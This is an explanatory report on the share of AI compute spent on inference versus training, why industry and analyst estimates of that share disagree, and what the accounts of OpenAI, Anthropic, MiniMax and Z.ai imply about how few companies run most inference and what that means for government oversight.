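# How much AI compute goes to inference, and how few companies run it

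## What inference is and why it matters who runs it

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a picture, software or an action on a computer. Training is the earlier process that gives the model its abilities. Both use computing capacity, or compute, and run on the same kinds of specialised chip. Inference produces a chatbot's replies to users. It also happens when a laboratory leaves a model practising on mathematics problems overnight, although no customer sees the results. Serving is the inference that a company runs for outside users.

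A model can do good or harm only when somebody runs it, so whoever runs it is well placed to notice misuse, refuse a request or cut off a customer. If a few companies run most of the world's inference, a government could in principle supervise the use of AI by supervising them. It would miss any inference run elsewhere. Outsiders have to estimate how much that is, because the companies mostly do not publish the quantities needed to work it out.

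### The life of one model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a useful example because its maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published figures that most leading laboratories withhold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, put the model roughly three to six months behind the strongest models on reasoning tests.

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. It reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. It uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, because different tokens pass through different parts of the network.

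In the first stage, pre-training, DeepSeek ran 33 trillion tokens of text and code through the model. The model predicted each next token, and the training software adjusted the parameters to make the prediction a little better. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximations. Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training costs about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Counting only the parameters in use, V4-Pro's pre-training therefore took about

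6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

In post-training, DeepSeek made separate specialist versions of the model for mathematics, coding and other fields, and improved each by reinforcement learning. The specialist produces many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, a checker or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the specialist's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, even though it happens during training, and people who count compute disagree about whether to list it under inference or training. Finally, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model, which wrote its own text and learned to match the specialists' predictions about that text. This step also required inference.

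DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. According to DeepSeek's model card (2026), users can either send requests to DeepSeek's API, an interface through which software uses a model that someone else runs, or download the parameters and run the model themselves. The download option makes V4-Pro an open-weight model.

From that day on, every answer uses more compute. Each token takes about 98 billion FLOP, so a thousand-token answer takes about 10^14, or one hundred-billionth of the pre-training compute, but the answers add up. In the appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, defines lifetime compute as pre-training plus post-training plus deployment. In Ord's simplified version, which leaves out the constants, deployment overtakes pre-training once users have generated as many tokens as the model trained on. With the constants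 included (6 FLOP per parameter per token for training, 2 for running), the crossing point for V4-Pro is three times its training data, or about 99 trillion tokens. As Ord understands it, commercial frontier models usually pass their crossing points.

### From a user to a chip

Suppose a paralegal asks a contract-review application to find the unusual clauses in a lease. A small software firm wrote the application, but it uses Claude, a model developed by the American company Anthropic. The firm can send the request straight to Anthropic's API or through a cloud marketplace, where a large cloud company offers other companies' models. Amazon sells Claude this way through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026), and Microsoft and Google also sell it through their clouds.

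However the request arrives, a server checks the customer's account, counts the tokens for the bill and passes the text of the lease to a group of chips that hold a copy of Claude's parameters. The chips process the whole lease, then generate the reply one token at a time. When a request comes through Bedrock, Amazon may be the owner of the marketplace, the operator of the data centre and the designer of the chip, which it calls Trainium. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's chips and cloud, according to Fortune.

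On Google's cloud, the chip may be a TPU. Google designs the TPU's architecture, Broadcom turns that into a physical design and places the orders, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, supplies many of the other machines. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all of these chips, whoever designs them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

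So the paralegal's question involves a law firm, a software firm, Anthropic and Amazon, with TSMC further back in the supply chain, and each firm sees something different. Because the owner of the chips may not be their user, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute developers use separately from the compute they own.

Other companies can run an open-weight model without its developer handling any requests. NVIDIA, for example, offers DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own site, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. A company with enough hardware can also host such a model itself, so no outside provider handles its requests.

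The usual unit for adding up capacity across Trainium, TPU and Nvidia machines is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's peak, then multiplies by the number of chips. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Google's seventh-generation TPU peaks at about 4.6 × 10^15, so each one counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, that site could do the arithmetic of V4-Pro's pre-training in about two hours. Real work achieves only a fraction of the peak, called the utilisation, so most of a working day would be a more realistic estimate.

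The unit suits training better than inference. Generating tokens one by one depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and peak arithmetic speed measures neither. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a separate index for inference, published in November 2026. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

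### Why rules began with training

For several years, training a model on more compute fairly predictably made it more capable, so lawmakers could use training compute as a convenient proxy for capability. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that a threshold in FLOP lets them target the handful of models most likely to have dangerous abilities and leave everyone else alone. Training was also easy to find because, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. Each run had one responsible developer and a final compute total that a regulator could use in a rule.

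The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. V4-Pro's pre-training is about 3 per cent below the European threshold. Ord reads the Act as counting post-training too, which would very likely put the model over the threshold.

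Using more compute to run a finished model doesn't affect whether it crosses any of these thresholds. Ansari says the regimes don't address inference. That is true of the thresholds but slightly overstated for Europe, because Ord notes that the code of practice under the AI Act requires developers to account for inference compute. Still, as Ord observed in the earlier essay, the regimes are basically designed to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them. A threshold that included inference would be much harder to write because it would depend on what the user was doing.

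### Ability that arrives after training

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and showed that its scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute it used on each question. DeepSeek's model works the same way and has three settings for how long it reasons. The choice of setting makes a large difference on some tasks and a small one on others.

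| V4-Pro's score (%) | No thinking | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Very hard mathematics (Apex) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE Verified) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

Some of the gain comes from the model having learned to use the extra time, because DeepSeek trained specialists separately for each setting. But the released version is a single model with one figure for training compute, and it is either mediocre or excellent at competition mathematics depending on how long it runs.

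Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying the inference on a task by ten has about the same effect as multiplying pre-training by three to ten. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under every threshold, might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference on each task. In one comparison on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes 28 of the 34 percentage points gained to letting the model reason up to 30 times longer.

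Others think this overstates the change. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that extra inference brings diminishing returns and stops helping past a certain number of tokens. The competition mathematics row above fits this pattern between "high" and "maximum", though the Apex row does not. Ord accepts that plateaus exist and thinks regulators should keep the thresholds, with adjustments. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model uses more tokens on a longer job, just as a person would take more hours, and that if the cost stays at the same small fraction of what the person would be paid, the improvement did not come from inference scaling. That seems a fair correction to forecasts of what AI will cost, but it matters less for who runs inference, since long jobs use a lot of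 it either way.

An agent is a model run in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and decides what to do next. DeepSeek's coding tests allowed up to 500 of these steps per task. Ansari argues that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent given tools and memory. If so, part of the agent's ability comes from software added after training.

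Whether the extra inference happens at deployment or during training matters as much as how much of it there is, because the two have rather different consequences for oversight. Ord distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the compute spent serving a request, from inference-during-training, where a developer runs a model at length and trains on its output.

If most of the growth in compute goes to deployment, each task uses more chips. If a task needs a hundred times as much compute, the same machines can run only 1 per cent as many copies of the model. Deployment is also easier to spread across sites than training, so a government that watches only the largest data centres would miss more of it.

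If the growth in inference goes into training, that inference stays inside the laboratory. The standard example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its makers let the network search through thousands of possible continuations, trained it to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. The final network was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, and even the lower rating was professional strength. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory make this cycle work for language models, but reinforcement learning on rollouts already used a lot of compute. xAI reportedly used about as much on it for the model Grok 4 as on pre-training. The European rules bring such a model under oversight only when the developer puts it on the market, so a company could run a very capable model in private for some time. Such use may also become harder to detect. Monitors can currently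 tell training from inference by the pattern of activity on the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two patterns may converge.

### The question and the quantities

Most inference, such as helping a paralegal with a lease, is harmless and needs no oversight. Inference is high-stakes if its failure or abuse could cause very large harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by running an agent that controls part of a power grid. The question is whether overseeing a few companies would cover most high-stakes inference.

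Governments require banks to check their customers to catch money laundering. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to put similar duties on companies that rent out compute for advanced AI development, and notes that the same companies also serve inference. Applying these checks to inference is difficult because training customers are few and book large machines for long periods, while inference arrives as an enormous number of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

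Coverage is the fraction of inference, or of dangerous inference, that a given set of overseers could observe. For high-stakes use it is a sum over the channels that requests can take:

coverage = Σ (share of high-stakes inference in the channel × fraction of it that the overseers there can observe).

In a made-up example, 80 per cent of high-stakes inference runs through the large clouds, and overseers there can observe half of it. Nobody can observe the rest, so coverage is 40 per cent of all high-stakes inference.

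Putting real numbers on this takes a series of estimates: how much AI compute goes to inference, how much of that is serving users rather than work inside the laboratories, which companies control the chips, which companies serve models on them, and which countries the machines are in. The countries matter because a government can compel only those within its reach. Shares of total inference are easier to estimate than shares of high-stakes inference, and the two could differ a lot. Ordinary office work might run almost entirely on a few clouds while the people with the most to hide rent machines elsewhere. So the answer also depends on how much capable inference is available outside the large clouds, and on how much of it a serious misuse would need.

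## Choosing what to count, and why published shares disagree

Anyone who publishes an inference share has to choose a numerator, a denominator and a unit, and most publishers leave at least one unstated. The consultancy Deloitte puts inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, while ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) forecasts that inference won't overtake training until 2033. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

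### One laboratory, three answers

A hypothetical laboratory uses 100 units of computing in a year: 40 for serving customers, 25 for reinforcement-learning rollouts, 25 for other experiments and 10 for the final training runs of the models it releases.

If we sort this work by purpose, inference's share is 40 per cent, because only the 40 units of serving count and everything else goes into making better models. If we sort it by type of operation, rollouts also count as inference, and the share is 65 per cent. Some people compare serving only with final training runs, which gives 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 80 per cent.

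The 80 per cent figure is the least useful of these because it leaves out half of the laboratory's compute. The mistake is easy to make because "the cost of training a model" often means the final run alone. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took roughly 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the example, final runs take 10 units out of 60, or 17 per cent, which is within that range.

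The 65 per cent figure has a weakness too, because the 25 units of "other experiments" probably include more inference. Laboratories run trained models to write synthetic data for training later models, to evaluate each new model, and to provide their researchers with coding agents. If this inference took up 10 of those 25 units, the share by operation would rise to 75 per cent, while the share by purpose would stay at 40 per cent. Denain and Wu list synthetic data under research, which is usual and makes sense if the aim is to understand a company's budget.

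Internal agents could make the gap between the two methods much wider. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The starting point may have been small, so this growth rate doesn't show how much compute the agents use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, divides up the compute of a leading company that has automated much of its research. Experiments take 35 per cent, synthetic data 20 per cent and running the AI researchers themselves 5 to 10 per cent. Training runs and outside customers seem to get 20 per cent each, since the parts then add up to about 100. Inference would be 20 per cent of the company's compute if counted by purpose, but 45 to 50 per cent if counted by operation, which adds synthetic data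 and the AI researchers, even before counting any inference inside the experiments.

Oversight needs both the serving share and the inference share. The serving share is the part of a developer's computing that answers outside users, and it limits how much anyone could learn by watching customers. The inference share also includes models that the developer runs for itself, so a dangerous agent inside a laboratory would count only in the inference share. The denominator for both should be all of the developer's computing, including failed experiments.

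### The same work in different units

Suppose the laboratory's units are chip-hours, where one unit is some fixed number of chips in use for an hour. To get from chip-hours to FLOP, we multiply by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation. Denain and Wu go the other way, from FLOP to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, because it involves so much inference. Their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning and their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent, which suggests how uncertain the figure is. They also expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs.

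Suppose utilisation is 30 per cent in the final runs, 20 per cent in other experiments and 10 per cent in serving and rollouts. The 100 units of chip time then contain 3 units of arithmetic for final runs, 5 for experiments, 4 for serving and 2.5 for rollouts, or 14.5 in all.

| Share of the example laboratory's computing | In chip-hours | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, out of everything | 40% | 28% |
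| Serving and rollouts, out of everything | 65% | 45% |
| Serving, out of serving and final runs | 80% | 57% |

Inference's share falls below half, even though the laboratory's work hasn't changed. Chip-hours are probably the better unit for asking who runs models, because a chip waiting for data from memory is still being used to serve a request. FLOP is the natural unit for comparisons with training thresholds.

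Inference's share of spending matches its share of chip-hours only if every chip-hour costs the same, and it may not. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* notes that operators can reuse older hardware for inference. If the laboratory served its customers on chips that cost half as much as the rest, serving would account for 20 out of 80 units of spending, or 25 per cent. The share also depends on whose spending is counted. A developer's costs are different from what customers pay a cloud company, which includes the cloud company's profit.

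Power is easier to observe, because data centres need grid connections, but newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripling in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its capacity in H100-equivalents rose about 4.5-fold. If a company trains on its newest chips and serves on its older ones, inference's share will be larger when measured in gigawatts than in peak speed.

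Analysts could also count servers shipped. But they would have to label each server as a training or an inference machine when it leaves the factory, and its owner can switch it between the two every night.

Shipments also differ from the installed fleet, which includes chips bought in earlier years. Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise of the Neoscalers* (2026) puts inference at somewhat over 40 per cent of installed AI compute, but at more than 75 per cent of future demand. Suppose the fleet tripled in a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's did in 2025, and three-quarters of the added capacity went to inference. The inference share would rise from 40 per cent to (40 + 150) ÷ 300, or 63 per cent. A share therefore needs a date as well as a unit. Expectations about new demand can also change quickly. In February 2025, Alvarez & Marsal (2025) quoted a capacity planner, recently at one of the three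 largest cloud companies, who attributed 80 per cent of new demand to training and expected the ratio to reverse only by 2030 to 2032.

### Which AI, and whose

A lot of AI computing goes to things other than the chatbots and agents that most people asking about inference have in mind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, used a good part of the rest. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about as much compute for recommenders as for frontier AI.

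A recommender runs every time somebody opens an app, so inference is probably a large part of its computing. If frontier laboratories have 45 per cent of the world's AI compute and use half of it for inference, and everyone else uses 80 per cent for inference (a guess for illustration), the world's inference share is 0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × 80, or about 67 per cent. Estimates of "half" and "two-thirds" would then both be correct, the first for frontier models and the second for all AI.

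Google's figures from before ChatGPT offer some support for this. The company reported that inference took about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021.

Deciding which machines to count for each developer raises a similar problem. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI leaves out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might add about 25 per cent to the total, or 50 per cent at most. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's own compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and serving. If the total grew by 25 per cent, all of it serving, the serving share would rise from about half to about 60 per cent (75 ÷ 125). Epoch AI calls the decision to leave these machines out debatable, because OpenAI historically received a fifth of the revenue from those services. Since April 2026 it has received none, which strengthens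 the case for counting the machines as Microsoft's. Under either method, they matter to a regulator who wants to know how many people use OpenAI's models and through whom.

### Tracing the industry's figures

Besides Deloitte, McKinsey and ABI Research, several market researchers publish a split between inference and training. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) covers spending on AI platforms. Gartner's forecast covers rented AI infrastructure, according to IT之家's *Gartner预估2026年AI推理支出首次超越模型训练* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* covers data centres. The table gives inference as a share of inference and training together. The McKinsey percentages and the ABI figure for 2035 are calculated from the gigawatts those firms publish.

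| Source | Inference share | What the source counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 33% in 2023, 50% in 2025, about 67% in 2026 | "All compute", with no unit given |
| Futurum Group | 26% in 2022, 59% in 2025, 72% in 2030 | Spending on one category of AI infrastructure services |
| Gartner, via IT之家 | 55% in 2026, 59% in 2027 | Spending on rented cloud infrastructure built for AI |
| McKinsey | 48% in 2025, 60% in 2030 | Data-centre power demand, including search and recommenders |
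| JLL | Under half in 2025, possibly over half in 2027 | Data-centre workloads |
| ABI Research | Over half by 2033, at most 57% in 2035 | Power capacity used by "external" cloud workloads |

Deloitte's figure is the one that other people repeat, and it has the weakest basis. Deloitte cites only the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by the chief executive of SambaNova, which sells AI chips. The article puts training ahead of inference by about two to one in 2023, refers to an "emerging consensus" that they would be roughly equal in 2025, and predicts that inference will pull ahead in 2026. It gives no number for 2026 and no method for any year, so Deloitte seems to have extended the series itself to get two-thirds.

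Deloitte also doesn't say whether it counts post-training as training or inference. It repeats an Nvidia estimate that post-training takes, in aggregate, 30 times the compute of the original training, whereas the two were reported to be roughly equal for xAI's Grok 4. If Nvidia's estimate were anywhere near right, switching rollouts between training and inference would change the shares far more than any growth in the number of customers.

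By August 2026 the forecast was being reported as fact. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts inference's current share of AI compute at two-thirds, double its share in 2023. In November, Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads*, reported the same fraction from Positron AI, which sells inference servers. Neither the investor nor the vendor has an obvious way to measure the world's AI compute, and Alvarez & Marsal's June figure is lower, at 40-odd per cent of installed capacity. Activant also reports that more than half of the fleet at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, now serves inference. That figure comes from the company that runs the machines, but it covers only one fleet.

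The spending figures from Futurum and Gartner have clearer labels, but they cover a small part of the market. Futurum's 59 per cent is $23.1 billion of managed inference against $16.3 billion of training. Gartner's category totals about $42 billion in 2026, of which $23.3 billion is inference. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI, so Gartner's category can't include all the computing that frontier developers rent, let alone what Google and Meta own. Futurum keeps its detailed definitions for subscribers, but its category probably mostly reflects ordinary businesses that buy AI services and have little reason to train large models. The difference in scope is clear in the early figures. Futurum puts training at 74 per cent of spending in 2022, whereas inference had used most of the energy on Google's own machines just before then.

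McKinsey forecasts that inference will grow from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030, and training from 23.1 to 62.2. At its average growth rates, 35 per cent a year for inference and 22 per cent for training, both reach about 28 gigawatts in 2026. McKinsey's forecast is therefore much closer to JLL's and Gartner's than its headline suggests. The article says that inference will overtake training "by 2030", which readers may take to mean around 2030.

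The numbers come from McKinsey's demand model, whose workings are not public, and there are reasons to doubt them. McKinsey puts AI at 53 per cent of data-centre demand in 2025, while JLL puts it at about a quarter of workloads. McKinsey's numbers also look high given how many chips exist. At OpenAI's ratio of power to H100-equivalents, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts, half of McKinsey's 44. Older chips need more power for the same speed, which probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. McKinsey itself warns that better chips and smaller models could slow the growth of inference to between 4 and 7 per cent a year. Inference would then reach only 25 to 29 gigawatts in 2030, less than a third of the total if training still grew as forecast.

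ABI Research's late date comes mainly from its scope. It projects that inference will use 2 gigawatts in 2026 and 46 in 2035. The 2026 figure can't cover the whole world's inference, because OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing that year for serving. ABI's chart, *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026), covers "external" workloads, which presumably means work that cloud companies do for outside customers rather than for their own products, though ABI's public pages don't define the term. The dataset behind the chart, *AI Cloud Workloads* (2026), costs at least $7,500. Its list of categories shows that ABI counts fine-tuning and the training of traditional machine-learning models as training, which would push the crossover later.

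*AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration* (Hart, 2026) reports a United Nations University institute's estimate that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy, which is higher than Deloitte's figure. Including every recommender system could produce a number like that, and so could comparing serving only with final training runs, as in the example laboratory. Without knowing what the estimate counts, we cannot tell whether either explains the figure, and it would be a mistake to apply it to frontier models.

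### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, instead collects the splits between training and inference that large developers have reported, in spending or in energy, and finds inference at 60 to 80 per cent. It then projects that frontier laboratories will increase both training and inference compute by four to five times a year until 2030. If both grow at the same rate, their ratio stays the same, so the projection implies no large shift towards inference.

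Its reason is that a developer can trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. A model with more training needs less inference to give equally good answers. Suppose ten times as much training cuts the inference needed to a tenth. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then get the same results with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI calculates that even if the exchange rate were very lopsided, the split that uses the least compute would still give training about a fifth.

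This seems a better guide than the industry forecasts, because a reader can follow its argument and dispute a particular step. The 60 to 80 per cent figure is less reliable because it mixes units and companies. It also compares inference with "training", while Epoch AI's later, roughly even split for OpenAI compares serving with all research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) projects that the world's inference capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year. That projection describes how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all of them served one model, not how much inference they will actually run.

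Epoch AI mentions two ways the balance could shift. If power for very large training sites became scarce or expensive, developers would put more of their computing into inference, which they can spread over many smaller sites. The balance could also shift with open-weight models, whose developers have little reason to spend more on training to make inference cheaper, because other people pay for the inference. Epoch AI sets this case aside because open models tend to lag behind the frontier, but it matters for oversight, since much of that inference may run on machines the developer never sees.

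## Estimating one company's split from its accounts

A developer has to pay for its computing, so its accounts should show roughly how much goes to customers and how much to research. The calculation is simple when both costs are known:

serving share = cost of serving ÷ (cost of serving + cost of research compute).

Often only the research cost is public. Analysts then estimate the cost of serving from the gross margin, which is the fraction of revenue left after a company has paid the direct costs of what it sold. For an AI developer the main direct cost is the computing that answers its users, so

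cost of serving ≈ revenue × (1 − gross margin).

### OpenAI and Anthropic up to 2025

The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Journalists saw documents OpenAI had given its investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two, so that OpenAI had spent $2 billion on it in 2024. Epoch AI added this to the training compute, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two, and got $5 billion for research and training together. Inference was therefore $1.8 billion out of $6.8 billion, or about 26 per cent. If Epoch AI had guessed three years, inference's share would have been 23 per cent.

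The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter in them was a projection. Epoch AI checked the inference figure against revenue of about $3.7 billion, which implied a plausible margin of about 50 per cent. But *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a higher cost of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting in the same year, which would raise the share to 32 per cent. It also puts the growth in OpenAI's research compute spending from 2024 to 2025 at around 2.3-fold. Working back from its 2025 figure gives about $3.6 billion for research compute in 2024, instead of $5 billion. The evidence for 2024 probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than between a quarter and a third.

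Sevilla and colleagues used the margin method for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $13.1 billion and its reported margin after inference costs was 33 per cent, so inference cost about $8.8 billion. Research compute cost $8.3 billion, which puts inference at 51 per cent of the combined cost. Sevilla and colleagues raised their inference figure in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter. Their essay still assigns 40 per cent of staff pay to running models because inference supposedly takes 40 per cent of compute, which looks like a leftover from before the revision.

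This seems to be the latest public split for OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Together these imply adjusted costs of nearly $21 billion, but they don't show how much of that was for compute, or how much of the compute was for customers.

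Epoch AI applied the same method to Anthropic. According to The Information, Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 at a gross margin of 40 per cent, and spent $4.1 billion on training its models. On these figures, serving cost $2.7 billion (4.5 × 0.6), which is 40 per cent of the $6.8 billion total for training and serving.

Anthropic's later accounts fit this fairly well. Revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, and compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months. To reach Epoch AI's total, Anthropic would have had to spend another $2.4 billion in the last quarter, up from about $2 billion in the third, which is believable for a company growing so fast. The accounts therefore support the total, but they don't confirm how it was divided between serving and training.

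Two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their figures don't come from leaks.

| Developer and period | Serving | Research compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% |
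| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% |

Both Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, and when somebody else runs one, the cost appears in that operator's accounts. Z.ai's serving share therefore doesn't show that hardly anyone uses its models. For any open-weight developer, the share describes the company's own business and is a poor measure of how much its models are used.

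### One model instead of one year

A yearly split compares the cost of running this year's models with the cost of developing next year's. Sevilla and colleagues tried to follow a single generation instead. They used the term "GPT-5 bundle" for everything OpenAI sold between 7 August and 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model.

The bundle earned about $6.1 billion. Nobody has published OpenAI's inference costs for those four months, so the estimate assumes that they were the same share of revenue as over the whole year. That gives about $4.1 billion (6.1 ÷ 13.1 × $8.8 billion), and networking and other equipment added $0.2 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 30 per cent. Salaries, marketing and administration used up that margin, so OpenAI roughly broke even on running the models before it paid for any research or gave Microsoft its share of revenue.

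The estimate's weak point is its assumption that costs follow revenue. OpenAI's video app Sora, for example, brought in very little money during those months, but making its videos cost an estimated $250 million. That is small next to $4 billion, but a bigger free product could have made the estimate badly wrong.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, including salaries and data, in the four months before GPT-5 came out. Over the whole year, compute was about 55 per cent of such spending. If the same was true of those months, developing GPT-5 took about $2.8 billion of compute and serving the bundle took about $4 billion, so serving would be close to 60 per cent of the total. Any way of assigning research to one model is arbitrary, since GPT-5 drew on earlier reasoning models and its own research will help later ones. The yearly figure is more useful for oversight because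 it describes what the machines were doing at a given time.

### How little of the research is the final run

Accounts can also help show how much of the research compute went to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. They divided the estimated cost of training each company's released models by its research spending in a period starting one quarter earlier, because a company pays for a model's research some months before the release.

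OpenAI's most expensive run in that comparison was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give

70,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $400 million.

The final training runs for all the released models together cost about $500 million out of $5 billion. Counting only those runs alongside OpenAI's $1.8 billion of inference would make inference look like almost 80 per cent of its compute instead of about a quarter.

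The percentages for the Chinese companies are less certain than they look. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's percentage falls to 12.2, which is too low because the research behind those models is still in the denominator. Denain and Wu also use $141 million for research spending in the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown has $142 million for only the last nine of those months. Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside computing companies but not any machines it owns, so its final runs may be an even smaller part of its research than 12.3 per cent. None of these problems is large enough to make final runs the main use of research compute.

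### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave outsiders much better evidence on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

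The filing shows that most of that bill went to research and development. An estimated share of under a third went to serving Claude's customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so serving cost less than about $3 billion in six months.

This is a useful test of the margin method because an analyst without the split would have had to assume a margin. The table shows what different assumed margins imply for the half-year.

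| Assumed gross margin | Implied cost of serving | Implied share of the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.1 billion | 91% |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | 73% |
| 70% | $4.9 billion | 55% |
| 85% | $2.4 billion | 27% |

Somebody who knew the 2025 figures would have found the first three margins reasonable, even generous, but all three give a share for serving that is far too high. Serving falls below a third of the compute bill only if the margin is above 82 per cent. The headline of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a margin in that range. If it is the margin on serving customers over the same period, serving took about 27 per cent of the compute bill, which agrees with Downing.

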